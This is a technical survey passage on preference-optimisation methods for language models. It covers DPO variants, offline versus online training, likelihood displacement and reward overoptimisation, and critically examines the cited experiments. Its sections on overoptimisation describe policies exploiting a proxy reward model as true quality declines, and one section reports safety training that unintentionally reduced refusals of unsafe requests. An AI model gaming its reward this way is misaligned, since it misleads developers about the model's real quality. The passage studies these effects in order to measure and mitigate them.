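Swamy and colleagues trained three reward models from the same checkpoint and data: an ordinary one, one made of the policy's token log-probabilities without a reference policy, and DPO's. The ordinary model predicted held-out preferences best. Requiring the reward to be a sum over tokens made the predictions worse, and adding the reference policy made them worse again. As $n$ increased, the models ranked in the same order when used to choose the best of $n$ generated responses.

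Zhang and colleagues emphasized this difference more than the earlier studies did. They used single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with 4,700 training prompts. They used a reward model based on Mistral-7B in place of the true reward, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters as policies. In each of iterative DPO's three rounds, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt in a third of the dataset, and the explicit reward model chose the best and worst as a new pair. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both model sizes.

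Both kinds of reward model then scored between 2 and 16 new responses to each test prompt. The explicit model identified the best and worst responses more accurately, however many responses there were. Its predicted preference probabilities on validation data were also closer to the true ones.

The set-up may explain some of this advantage. According to the main text, all experiments used the same learning rate and batch size, but the appendix lists a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for the explicit model and $10^{-6}$ for DPO. With a batch size of 64 and one pass over the data, DPO made only about 73 updates, so its implicit reward may have been undertrained. The "true" reward was also a transformer that outputs a single score, like the explicit model, which may have made it easier for that model to imitate.

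Zhang and colleagues argue that the implicit reward model is too flexible. At 1.4 billion parameters, its output layer has about 103 million weights, while the explicit model's has about 2,000. When they trained both kinds of model on randomly labelled pairs, DPO memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's loss stayed at the level of guessing.

But the explicit model has more than a billion other weights, and with longer training it could probably memorise the labels too. So the test may measure how quickly each kind of model fits noise rather than what each can represent. Slow memorisation would still help in practice, because developers usually make only a few passes over the data.

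### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour a generation-verification gap as the explanation, which exists when recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. A person can judge a route through a maze just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at each junction.

If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a limited dataset may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Training the policy against the reward model then restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline DPO searches the full class of policies, because a policy's next-token probabilities must already reflect how good the possible continuations are. Shi and colleagues' theorem about sparse rewards formalizes this idea in a special case.

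The reward model adds a bias toward simple rewards among those that fit the labels, but no information, so this account is compatible with the data-processing inequality. With unlimited data, that bias would make no difference and the gap should disappear.

Swamy and colleagues compared this explanation with others.

- *More training examples.* Extra samples might make the optimisation easier even if they contain no new information. Adding prompts nearly tripled the online training set but hardly changed the win rate.

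- *A wider range of data.* Explicit reward models might be better at learning from varied responses. But online training still improved a DPO policy when all the recorded responses came from one model.

- *Better regularisation.* Online methods might stay closer to the reference policy. But both conditions used the same regulariser, and HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, still trails PPO on summarisation.

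- *Better generalisation.* Explicit reward models did generalise better, but Swamy and colleagues regard this as something that still needs an explanation, since both kinds of model had the same data and starting weights.

To support their account, they first showed that judging summaries is relatively easy: a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of $n$ responses about as well as one of the same size. They then tested two tasks on which the gap should close. The first was writing two-word summaries, which should be about as simple as judging them, and online training improved on offline DPO by only about 1 percentage point. The second used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the response in the right order. Judging a response then requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it.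 With this reward, online training gave no improvement.

Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out the alternatives. A post has far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so a dataset of the same size covers the two-word summaries better. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the reference summary may be too inaccurate to label fresh samples usefully. The result on the dataset built from the supervised model's own responses is harder to reconcile with the theory. If filtering the labels through a simple reward model were enough, the first online round should have beaten offline DPO on that dataset too.

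### Distilling preference probabilities

If the explicit reward model is responsible for much of the gain, a developer could use it without generating anything. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation). It first fits an explicit model to the comparisons and records the probability $\hat p$ that it gives to each recorded winner. The policy then minimises

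$$-\Big[\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p\big)\log p_\theta+(1-\alpha)(1-\hat p)\log(1-p_\theta)\Big],$$

averaged over the dataset, where $p_\theta$ is the probability that DPO's implicit reward gives to the same winner. With $\alpha=1$, this is DPO's loss. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\hat p=0.7$, the target probability is 0.76, so training stops widening the gap once the implicit reward of the winner is 1.15 higher. DPO would keep widening it.

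Fisch and colleagues had already distilled a reward model into the policy, but they used a squared error to match score differences. Both methods train only on the recorded pairs. The table gives results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each win rate averages two comparisons, one against the starting model's responses and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Responses used to train the policy | Preference signal | Win rate |
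|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Original labels (DPO) | 63.3% |
| Recorded | Explicit scores (Fisch and colleagues' method) | 64.6% |
| Recorded | Explicit probabilities and labels (DP3O) | 68.0% |
| Fresh, three rounds | Labels from the implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Fresh, three rounds | Labels from the explicit model (iterative DPO) | 72.7% |
| Fresh, three rounds | Probabilities from the explicit model | 74.3% |

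Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but it closes only half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. It took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO, so they claim a 42% saving in training time over iterative DPO.

The explicit model explains only part of the gain in the table. Switching from implicit to explicit labels on fresh responses added 5.9 points, and switching from recorded to fresh responses, with explicit probabilities in both cases, added 6.3. The two changes contributed about equally in this experiment, but the fresh pairs were also the best and worst of eight responses, which probably gave a clearer contrast than the recorded pairs.

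Fresh responses can make results worse when the reward model is bad. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, iterative DPO beat its starting model on only 17% of prompts, compared with 52% for offline DPO and 54% for DP3O. When they flipped 30%, iterative DPO did better than offline DPO, but DP3O did better than both.

Another test raises doubts about what the win rates measure. Zhang and colleagues replaced the explicit model with a language model prompted to act as a judge, and trained the policy only on the judge's probabilities. The judge agreed with the true preference on 52% of pairs, which is close to chance, yet the resulting policy beat its starting model on 70% of prompts. The policy trained with the explicit model, which was right on 82% of pairs, beat the starting model on 77%. A control run with random probabilities would be useful too.

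Gains were smaller on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2 with length correction, DP3O scored 17.6% with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 16.6% for the method of Fisch and colleagues. With Llama-3-8B, DP3O scored 19.3%, compared with 18.2% for DPO. The DPO results came from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain gaps of this size. DP3O also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 28.1% to 23.5% for Mistral and from 46.3% to 43.3% for Llama.

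### Matching online training with old responses

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) closed the gap with two additions to an existing loss, which change how the policy learns from recorded responses.

1. Every $k$ steps, it replaces the reference model with the policy from the previous step.
2. Before computing the loss, it limits the ratio of each token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model to a range of 0.22 to 4.48.

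They applied these changes to DPO, to KTO (which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad), and to GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a value network. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the public reward model ArmoRM, which labelled both the recorded and the fresh responses.

Ordinary online training achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training on AlpacaEval 2. With updates to the reference model and a limit on token probabilities, offline training matched online training for all three losses. For GRPO, this modified offline training was more than six times faster than online training. The reference model updates accounted for most of the improvement, but closing the gap required both changes. With 27-billion-parameter models, the method still improved on ordinary offline training.

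In a separate test on mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated new responses every 64 steps instead of every step. Standard GRPO did significantly worse with this delay, but with the changes it reached the same 59.3% accuracy as fully online training. Updating the reference model at every step made training collapse. Intervals of 12 to 24 steps avoided this and closed the gap within 1,000 steps. Longer intervals made learning slower but more stable.

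Liu and colleagues motivate the method with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. In their view, training works best when the responses match people's distorted sense of what the model is likely to produce. They acknowledge that nobody has shown the theory applies to text, and its relevance to mathematics is unclear. A simpler explanation is that a moving reference lets the policy change more overall through small steps, while the limit reduces the influence of tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot.

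The recorded responses also had to be close to what the model would write. Performance was significantly worse when training used only the quarter of the data with the lowest average log-probabilities, where the typical probability per token was between 36% and 70%. Tang and colleagues likewise found that the responses' closeness to the starting model mattered more than their quality.

### Which explanations the experiments separate

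The most useful experiments vary one factor and keep the others nearly fixed.

| Experiment | Kept fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, shuffled data | Responses and labels | Order | Most of the gap remained, except on chat |
| Tang and colleagues, data from strong policies | Prompts and labelling model | Source and quality of responses | Little improvement on the starting model |
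| Swamy and colleagues, one source of responses | Model that wrote the responses | GPT-4o or reward model as labeller | No gap in the first round |
| Zhang and colleagues, iterative training | Sampling procedure | Explicit or implicit labels | 72.7% against 66.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, standard losses | Labelling model and loss | Recorded or fresh responses | Fresh responses won by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 |

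Together, the experiments give strong evidence against data quality as the sole cause, and fairly strong evidence against coverage in the simple sense of having enough varied responses somewhere in the dataset. On-policy sampling is the best-supported explanation. It improves results even when the same model labels the recorded and fresh responses, and shuffling removes most of its benefit. But the success of *Humanline* shows that fresh samples are not always necessary if the recorded ones are close enough and the training procedure is suitable.

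The experiments also support a role for reward-model generalisation, because the labels on fresh responses have to be right. They do not show why explicit reward models generalise better, since a generation-verification gap, a less flexible output layer and slower memorisation all predict the same ranking of reward models. A better test than two-word summaries would vary the complexity of the true reward while keeping the length and range of responses fixed.

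Coverage, in the sense used in the proofs, is harder to rule out as an explanation. A dataset can contain good responses but lack comparisons linking them to the policy's current responses, as in the pairs from strong policies. Fresh sampling adds those comparisons at each stage, so a theorist could describe its benefit as better coverage of the differences that matter at the next stage.

Most of these experiments used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most used a neural network in place of the annotators, the final judge or both. Simulated annotators apply one consistent standard, whereas real annotators disagree and may change their standards when a model produces unfamiliar answers. A reward model trained on human labels is therefore likely to be less accurate than these results suggest, which would reduce the advantage of training on fresh responses without new human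 judgements.

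## Experiments on the loss, the regularisation and the training schedule

A developer who trains a policy on recorded comparisons has to choose a loss, a way to keep the policy near its starting point, and a stopping point for training. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) proved one bound that covers many of these choices. They also trained a model and measured the constants in the bound, which is rare in theoretical work.

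### One family of losses

For a comparison in which $y^w$ beat $y^l$, define the gap

$$z=\log\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\mu(y^w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\mu(y^l\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ is a base policy. Each method in the family adds up a loss $\ell(z)$ over the dataset and picks the policy with the lowest total from a class $\Pi$.

| Method | Loss $\ell(z)$ | Base policy $\mu$ | Constraint |
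|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ | Reference policy | None |
| IPO | $(\beta z-1)^2$ | Reference policy | None |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\tau-z)$ | Uniform | Supervised loss on the reference policy's responses |
| CPO | $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ | Uniform | Supervised loss on preferred responses |

Agarwal and colleagues treat a constraint as a smaller policy class $\Pi$. They treat early stopping the same way, because a short run can only reach policies near the starting point.

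The logistic loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, so its gradient always pushes the gap wider. The squared loss is lowest at $z=1/\beta$ and rises beyond it. (Some papers put IPO's target at $1/(2\beta)$, so the same $\beta$ can correspond to different targets.) If annotators choose a response with probability $\eta$, the expected logistic loss is lowest at $\beta z=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ and the expected squared loss at $\beta z=2\eta-1$.

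In the three-response example, DPO pushes C's probability towards 1. With $\beta=1$, the squared loss has a target gap of 1 between C and B, and C ends up with a probability of 19%. With $\beta=0.1$, the target is 10 and C ends up with 98%. A finite target therefore keeps the policy from concentrating on C only if $\beta$ is large enough.

### The bound

The theorem compares the learned policy $\pi$ with a benchmark $\pi^*$, the policy that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair at once. For DPO with Bradley-Terry labels, $\pi^*$ is the usual KL-regularised optimum. If the learned policy's expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the benchmark's, then

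$$\mathbb E_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_\star\varepsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C_\star\varepsilon}{c}.$$

Here $c$ is the curvature of the loss around its optimum, $R$ bounds the gaps, and $C_\star$ measures how well the data cover the benchmark's responses. In the proof, curvature turns the excess loss into an average squared error in the log-probabilities, and coverage carries that error over to the responses that $\pi^*$ would produce. The factor $e^R$ enters in the last step, because an error of $R$ in a log-probability can change the probability by a factor of $e^R$. (The printed theorem omits $C_\star$ from the first term, but the proof includes it.)

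Agarwal and colleagues recommend the squared loss because its curvature is $2\beta^2$ everywhere, while the curvature of the logistic loss, $\beta^2\sigma(\beta z)\sigma(-\beta z)$, shrinks like $\beta^2e^{-\beta z}$ as the gap widens.

But the benchmark changes with the loss. For the squared loss, the theorem assumes that win probability rises linearly with the reward gap and reaches 100% at a finite gap. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model. A tighter bound for the squared loss therefore guarantees a policy closer to a different benchmark, which may be worse.

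### The summarisation experiment

Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned on the preferred summaries in the TL;DR dataset. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with 32 comparisons per step. They combined the two losses with two base policies, the fine-tuned model and the uniform policy. They then used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the resulting summaries with those of the fine-tuned model.

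All four runs improved at a similar rate at first. Both logistic-loss runs peaked near step 2,000 and then collapsed, while the squared-loss runs kept their gains. Agarwal and colleagues estimated $R$ as the average gap in the last training batch and $c$ as the curvature at that gap.

| Loss | Base policy | $R$ | $c$ as reported | $c$ in units of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, $\beta=0.1$ (DPO) | Reference | 73.2 | 0.00066 | 0.0000066 |
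| Logistic, $\beta=0.1$ | Uniform | 72.9 | 0.00068 | 0.0000068 |
| Squared, $\beta=0.5$ (IPO) | Reference | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Squared, $\beta=0.5$ | Uniform | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The last column corrects the reported curvatures. For DPO, $\beta z$ is about 7.32, and $\sigma(7.32)\,\sigma(-7.32)\approx0.00066$, so the reported values appear to be second derivatives of the loss with respect to $\beta z$. The theorem uses derivatives with respect to $z$, which requires multiplying by $\beta^2$. The correction increases the ratio between the two curvatures from about 3,000 to about 76,000.

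With either set of units, the bound is uninformative for DPO. The theorem assumes that no log-probability is below $-R/4$, which by itself limits the divergence to about 18. Since $e^{73.2}$ is about $6\times10^{31}$, the last term improves on that limit only if $C_\star\varepsilon$ is below roughly $4\times10^{-36}$, which no dataset could achieve. The corresponding threshold for the squared loss is about 0.01.

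Even the second figure is generous. A 30-token summary with an average token probability of 30% has a log-probability of −36, so the assumption as printed requires $R$ to be at least 144 for both losses. The proof needs only a limit on how far the policy's log-probabilities differ from the benchmark's, so a smaller $R$ may be justified. But that limit must cover the maximum difference, and Agarwal and colleagues measured an average.

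The theorem correctly predicted which loss would do better, but because it takes $R$ as given, it did not predict that DPO would drive the gap to 73. Fisch and colleagues' explanation for DPO's instability, that it lacks a finite target, accounts for this better.

Some features of the set-up may have exaggerated the collapse. The learning rate rose until step 2,000, which is also when the logistic runs peaked, so a lower rate might have delayed the decline. The judge's instructions specified "very short" summaries, which would count against a policy that became wordy. However, the logistic runs collapsed even though every run included a small explicit KL penalty (coefficient 0.005).

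### Why preferred responses lose probability

In these runs, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell, steeply with the logistic loss and mildly with the squared loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement", and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it also occurs on test prompts.

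The loss permits it because it depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the preferred and the rejected response's log-probability. A small training step changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle.$$

This is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

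The lost probability can go to a response with the opposite meaning. Suppose that a model gives "No" 60%, "Never" 10% and "Yes" 30%, and that it represents them by the numbers −1, −2 and 1 on a single scale of agreement. "No" is less negative than "Never", so training the model to prefer "No" pushes it towards agreement. A push of one unit raises the ratio of "No" to "Never" from 6 to 16, which reduces the loss, but it also lowers "No" from 60% to 21% and raises "Yes" from 30% to 78%.

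Razin and colleagues observed this in real models by running DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers, and averaging the results over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred word, before and at its lowest | Words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96, 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85, 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
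| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65, 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The largest fall in probability was harmless because most of the lost probability went to the same word with different spacing or capitals, so the size of a fall does not reliably show how much damage it did.

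### Which comparisons cause it

Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the cause was pairs of responses that differ in only a few words. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation against the CHES score, a measure from their own analysis. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed internal representations, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The formula resembles the gradient expression above with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall.

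Models were trained on groups of 512 comparisons with low, middling or high CHES scores. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat comparisons, ranking the groups by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred responses lost probability in the highest-scoring groups and gained it in the lowest. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

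Here practitioners learned from theory which data to look at, though the theory is simplified in that it treats the internal representations as freely adjustable and training steps as infinitely small. The score also favours pairs with a long rejected response, so Razin and colleagues divide by length when they use it to filter data.

A response's probability can also fall for a reason that does not depend on similarity. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO raises a response's probability when its true win rate exceeds the rate that the policy implies. If the policy implies that A beats B 80% of the time and the true rate is 73%, DPO should lower A's probability relative to B's, which is an ordinary correction of an overconfident model.

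### Safety training that reduces refusals

The clearest harm occurred when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. When both responses were refusals, as they were for over 70% of the prompts, a separate reward model chose the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

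These were the models' own responses, so sampling from the starting policy does not prevent displacement. It may even make similar pairs more common. The experiment trained only on unsafe prompts, and adding ordinary requests might change the results.

Razin and colleagues compared several remedies:

- Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back.
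- Adding a supervised term, as RPO does, prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.
- Training on responses from many other models, with human labels, avoided displacement altogether.
- Replacing DPO's loss with IPO's did not prevent displacement in their single-prompt tests.

The remedies have a cost that the refusal rate cannot measure, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%.

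Later work mostly changes the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for penalties that rule out displacement by construction. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding a supervised term largely suppresses the fall in the probability of preferred responses, but the paper has no run without the term for comparison. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that read images, reports that DPO's implicit reward for preferred responses rose and then fell to about 2, compared with −25 for rejected ones. Since the implicit reward starts at zero, preferred responses were still more probable than before training.

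### When a falling likelihood is harmless

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that some fall is unavoidable in the standard pipeline. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first. The preferred responses then look like samples from the reference policy, so

$$\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}\Big]\approx-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

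which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. In their experiments, win rates rose as this quantity fell, and dropped only after it had fallen a long way.

Lowering the probability of a correct answer does more harm on tasks with few correct answers, such as mathematics and reasoning, because that probability is likely to shift to a wrong answer. On an open-ended request, it can shift to a paraphrase instead. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several studies found DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning.

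### Overoptimisation with a reward model

Researchers first measured overoptimisation carefully in training with a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the large one.

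With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. They chose the first formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

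The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and the PPO curve at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. For PPO, larger reward models lowered $b$ and left $a$ almost unchanged. Because the PPO peak depends exponentially on $a/b$, raising this ratio from 3 to 4 raises the KL divergence at the peak, $d^2$, from about 55 to about 400.

Theory explains the start of these curves. For a small KL budget $K$, the KL-regularised optimum gains about $\rho s\sqrt{2K}$ in true reward, where $s$ is the spread of the true reward over the initial policy's responses and $\rho$ is its correlation with the fitted reward. The shape of the later decline is an empirical finding. Gao and colleagues did not establish how the best budget depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies this question.

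### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for direct methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With low $\beta$, most runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse.

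IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than the other two methods at the same setting, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model hardly overoptimised. The smallest model drifted furthest, and its performance began to decline almost at once. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the data do not favour the formula's logarithmic form.

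These runs support Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the squared loss tolerates long training. The evidence that it produces a better policy is weaker. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models on comparisons of answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. IPO beat DPO by 3.2 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters (52.2% against 49.1%), but trailed it by 2.5 points at 7 billion (81.4% against 83.9%).

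### Weighting old comparisons by current probability

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation to DPO's built-in regularisation. When $z$ is small, DPO's loss is approximately a constant, minus a multiple of $z$, plus a multiple of $z^2$ that acts as the regulariser. If the pairs come from the current policy, the average gradient of the $z^2$ term is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty. If they come from the reference policy, this holds only at the start of training, and the match weakens as the policy moves away from the reference.

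Their remedy is to multiply each comparison's loss by

$$w=\min\Big\{\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)},\;w_{\max}\Big\}.$$

(The printed formula has a maximum, which would not cap the weight.) Without the cap, this importance weight lets recorded pairs replace fresh ones, provided the reference policy can produce everything the current policy does. But the variance is high, because a few comparisons can have enormous weights.

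In practice, the weight works largely as automatic early stopping. If both responses have become $e^{10}$ times less likely, the weight is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, so the comparison no longer affects training. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fell during training.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR for two passes through the data, again with a reward model as the true standard. With $\beta=0.01$, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while importance weighting and $\chi$PO avoided the decline. They then tested the methods on chat with $\beta=0.05$. The table's first two columns give win rates against the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

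| Method | Judged by a reward model | Judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised term (RPO) | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| $\chi$PO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance weights | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

The summarisation result is useful independent support for $\chi$PO because its proponents tested it on only one task. On chat, both $\chi$PO and the supervised term did worse than plain DPO according to GPT-4. Protection against overoptimisation matters most when $\beta$ is low and training is long, and it can worsen performance when plain DPO is already stable.

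### How much the choice of loss matters

Li compared 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs of each, and corrected for the number of comparisons. None was significantly better than the original DPO. SimPO, which divides log-probabilities by response length and drops the reference policy, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise reports no consistent gain from IPO, CPO, KTO or ORPO when generating product reviews.

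But Li's test could only detect large differences. ORPO, which includes a supervised term in its loss, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, yet the difference was not significant after correction. With this much variation between runs, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to reach significance. The result is therefore consistent with Li's estimate that the choice of loss changes the score by about 1 point, but also with several losses changing it by 4.

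Li also gave every method the same $\beta$ and learning rate, so only the loss varied, but $\beta$ does not mean the same thing in every formula. A developer would tune each method before comparing them, which might change the ranking.

### β and the length of training

A lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy and makes overoptimisation start earlier. The theorems on KL-regularised training imply this trade-off, but the values they give for $\beta$ depend on quantities a developer does not know. Agarwal and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The logistic loss did best at 0.1, while the squared loss showed no significant difference between the three values. The three-response example suggests that $\beta$ should matter for the squared loss too, so this result may be specific to the model and dataset.

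Early stopping can replace part of the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the penalty changed how far the policy moved from the initial policy, but not the true reward at a given KL distance. They compare its effect to early stopping and warn that the result may depend on their other settings. In theory, early stopping restricts which policies training can reach, but this general explanation doesn't determine when to stop.

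New data improves a reward model more than extra passes over the same data. Gao and colleagues found that training for four passes gave the same true reward as training for one, while four times as many comparisons gave a clearly better result. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely more accurate than guessing, whatever their size. Statistical theory predicts that new labels help more, since repeating a label adds no information, but it does not predict the threshold near 2,000 comparisons.

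For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a policy's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking recorded pairs. For IPO they did find a relationship, but it disappeared when they compared models of the same size. It is therefore safer to save several checkpoints during the first pass through the data and judge their outputs than to keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

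### Learning rate

There is less evidence about the learning rate than about any other setting. Agarwal and colleagues used $10^{-4}$ and Li used $10^{-6}$, but their models and optimisers differed, and neither varied the learning rate separately. A higher rate moves the policy further in the same number of steps, so a comparison at a fixed number of steps mixes the effect of the learning rate with that of the amount of optimisation. An informative ablation would compare rates at equal KL divergence.

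Theory offers little guidance here. The main theorems assume that training finds the best policy in its class, or comes close, without specifying how. Razin and colleagues' analysis assumes infinitely small steps, which implies that displacement is not caused only by too high a learning rate.

### The choice of reference policy

In Agarwal and colleagues' squared-loss runs, the fine-tuned model was a slightly but consistently better base policy than the uniform one. With the logistic loss, the uniform base was slightly ahead at first. DPO was well ahead after about 5,000 steps, but both policies had collapsed by then.

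The theorem gives only an indirect reason to expect an advantage for the fine-tuned model. The base policy changes the benchmark, although it does not appear in the bound. When the reference policy is the base, the benchmark is the policy that balances reward against distance from a competent model.

The reference can also change during training. In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues combined regular updates to the reference with limits on token ratios, and together these let offline training match online training. The theorem covers only a fixed base policy, so it doesn't address how often to update the reference.

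### Length penalties and length normalisation

When annotators tend to prefer longer responses, DPO can exaggerate that preference. Rafailov and colleagues measured the share of variation in the implicit reward that length alone could explain. This share was larger for small models and for policies held close to the reference, which suggests that more constrained models rely more on simple features. Song and colleagues' result on linear rewards can explain this after the fact, since it applies to length as to any other feature.

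One remedy subtracts a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the response length. Repeating the DPO derivation with this reward adds $\alpha(|y^w|-|y^l|)$ to the expression inside the logistic function. In Agarwal and colleagues' terms, this replaces the base policy with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$. The added term also has the same form as Xiong and colleagues' pessimistic margin, with length in place of uncertainty.

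The penalty does not prevent overoptimisation. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Rafailov and colleagues found that it changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell. In Nguyen and colleagues' chat test, the penalty raised the win rate by 2 points according to a reward model and lowered it by 13 according to GPT-4. Its benefit evidently depends on how strongly the judge favours long answers.

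Length normalisation goes further. SimPO's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y^w|}\log\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^l|}\log\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)-\gamma\Big),$$

which compares average log-probabilities per token and asks for a margin of $\gamma$. In Li's experiments, SimPO scored 10 points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 2 points above it at 7 billion.

This reversal is weak evidence about length normalisation itself, because SimPO also drops the reference policy and Li's settings suit it badly. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the average log-probabilities would have to differ by 5 to reach the margin, so a typical token of the preferred response would have to be about 150 times as likely as a typical token of the other. Training would push almost equally hard on every pair throughout. SimPO at 7 billion parameters was also unusually good at putting answers in the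 expected format, which further complicates the comparison of scores. Agarwal and colleagues leave length normalisation out of their theorem.

### Implementation details in PPO and its relatives

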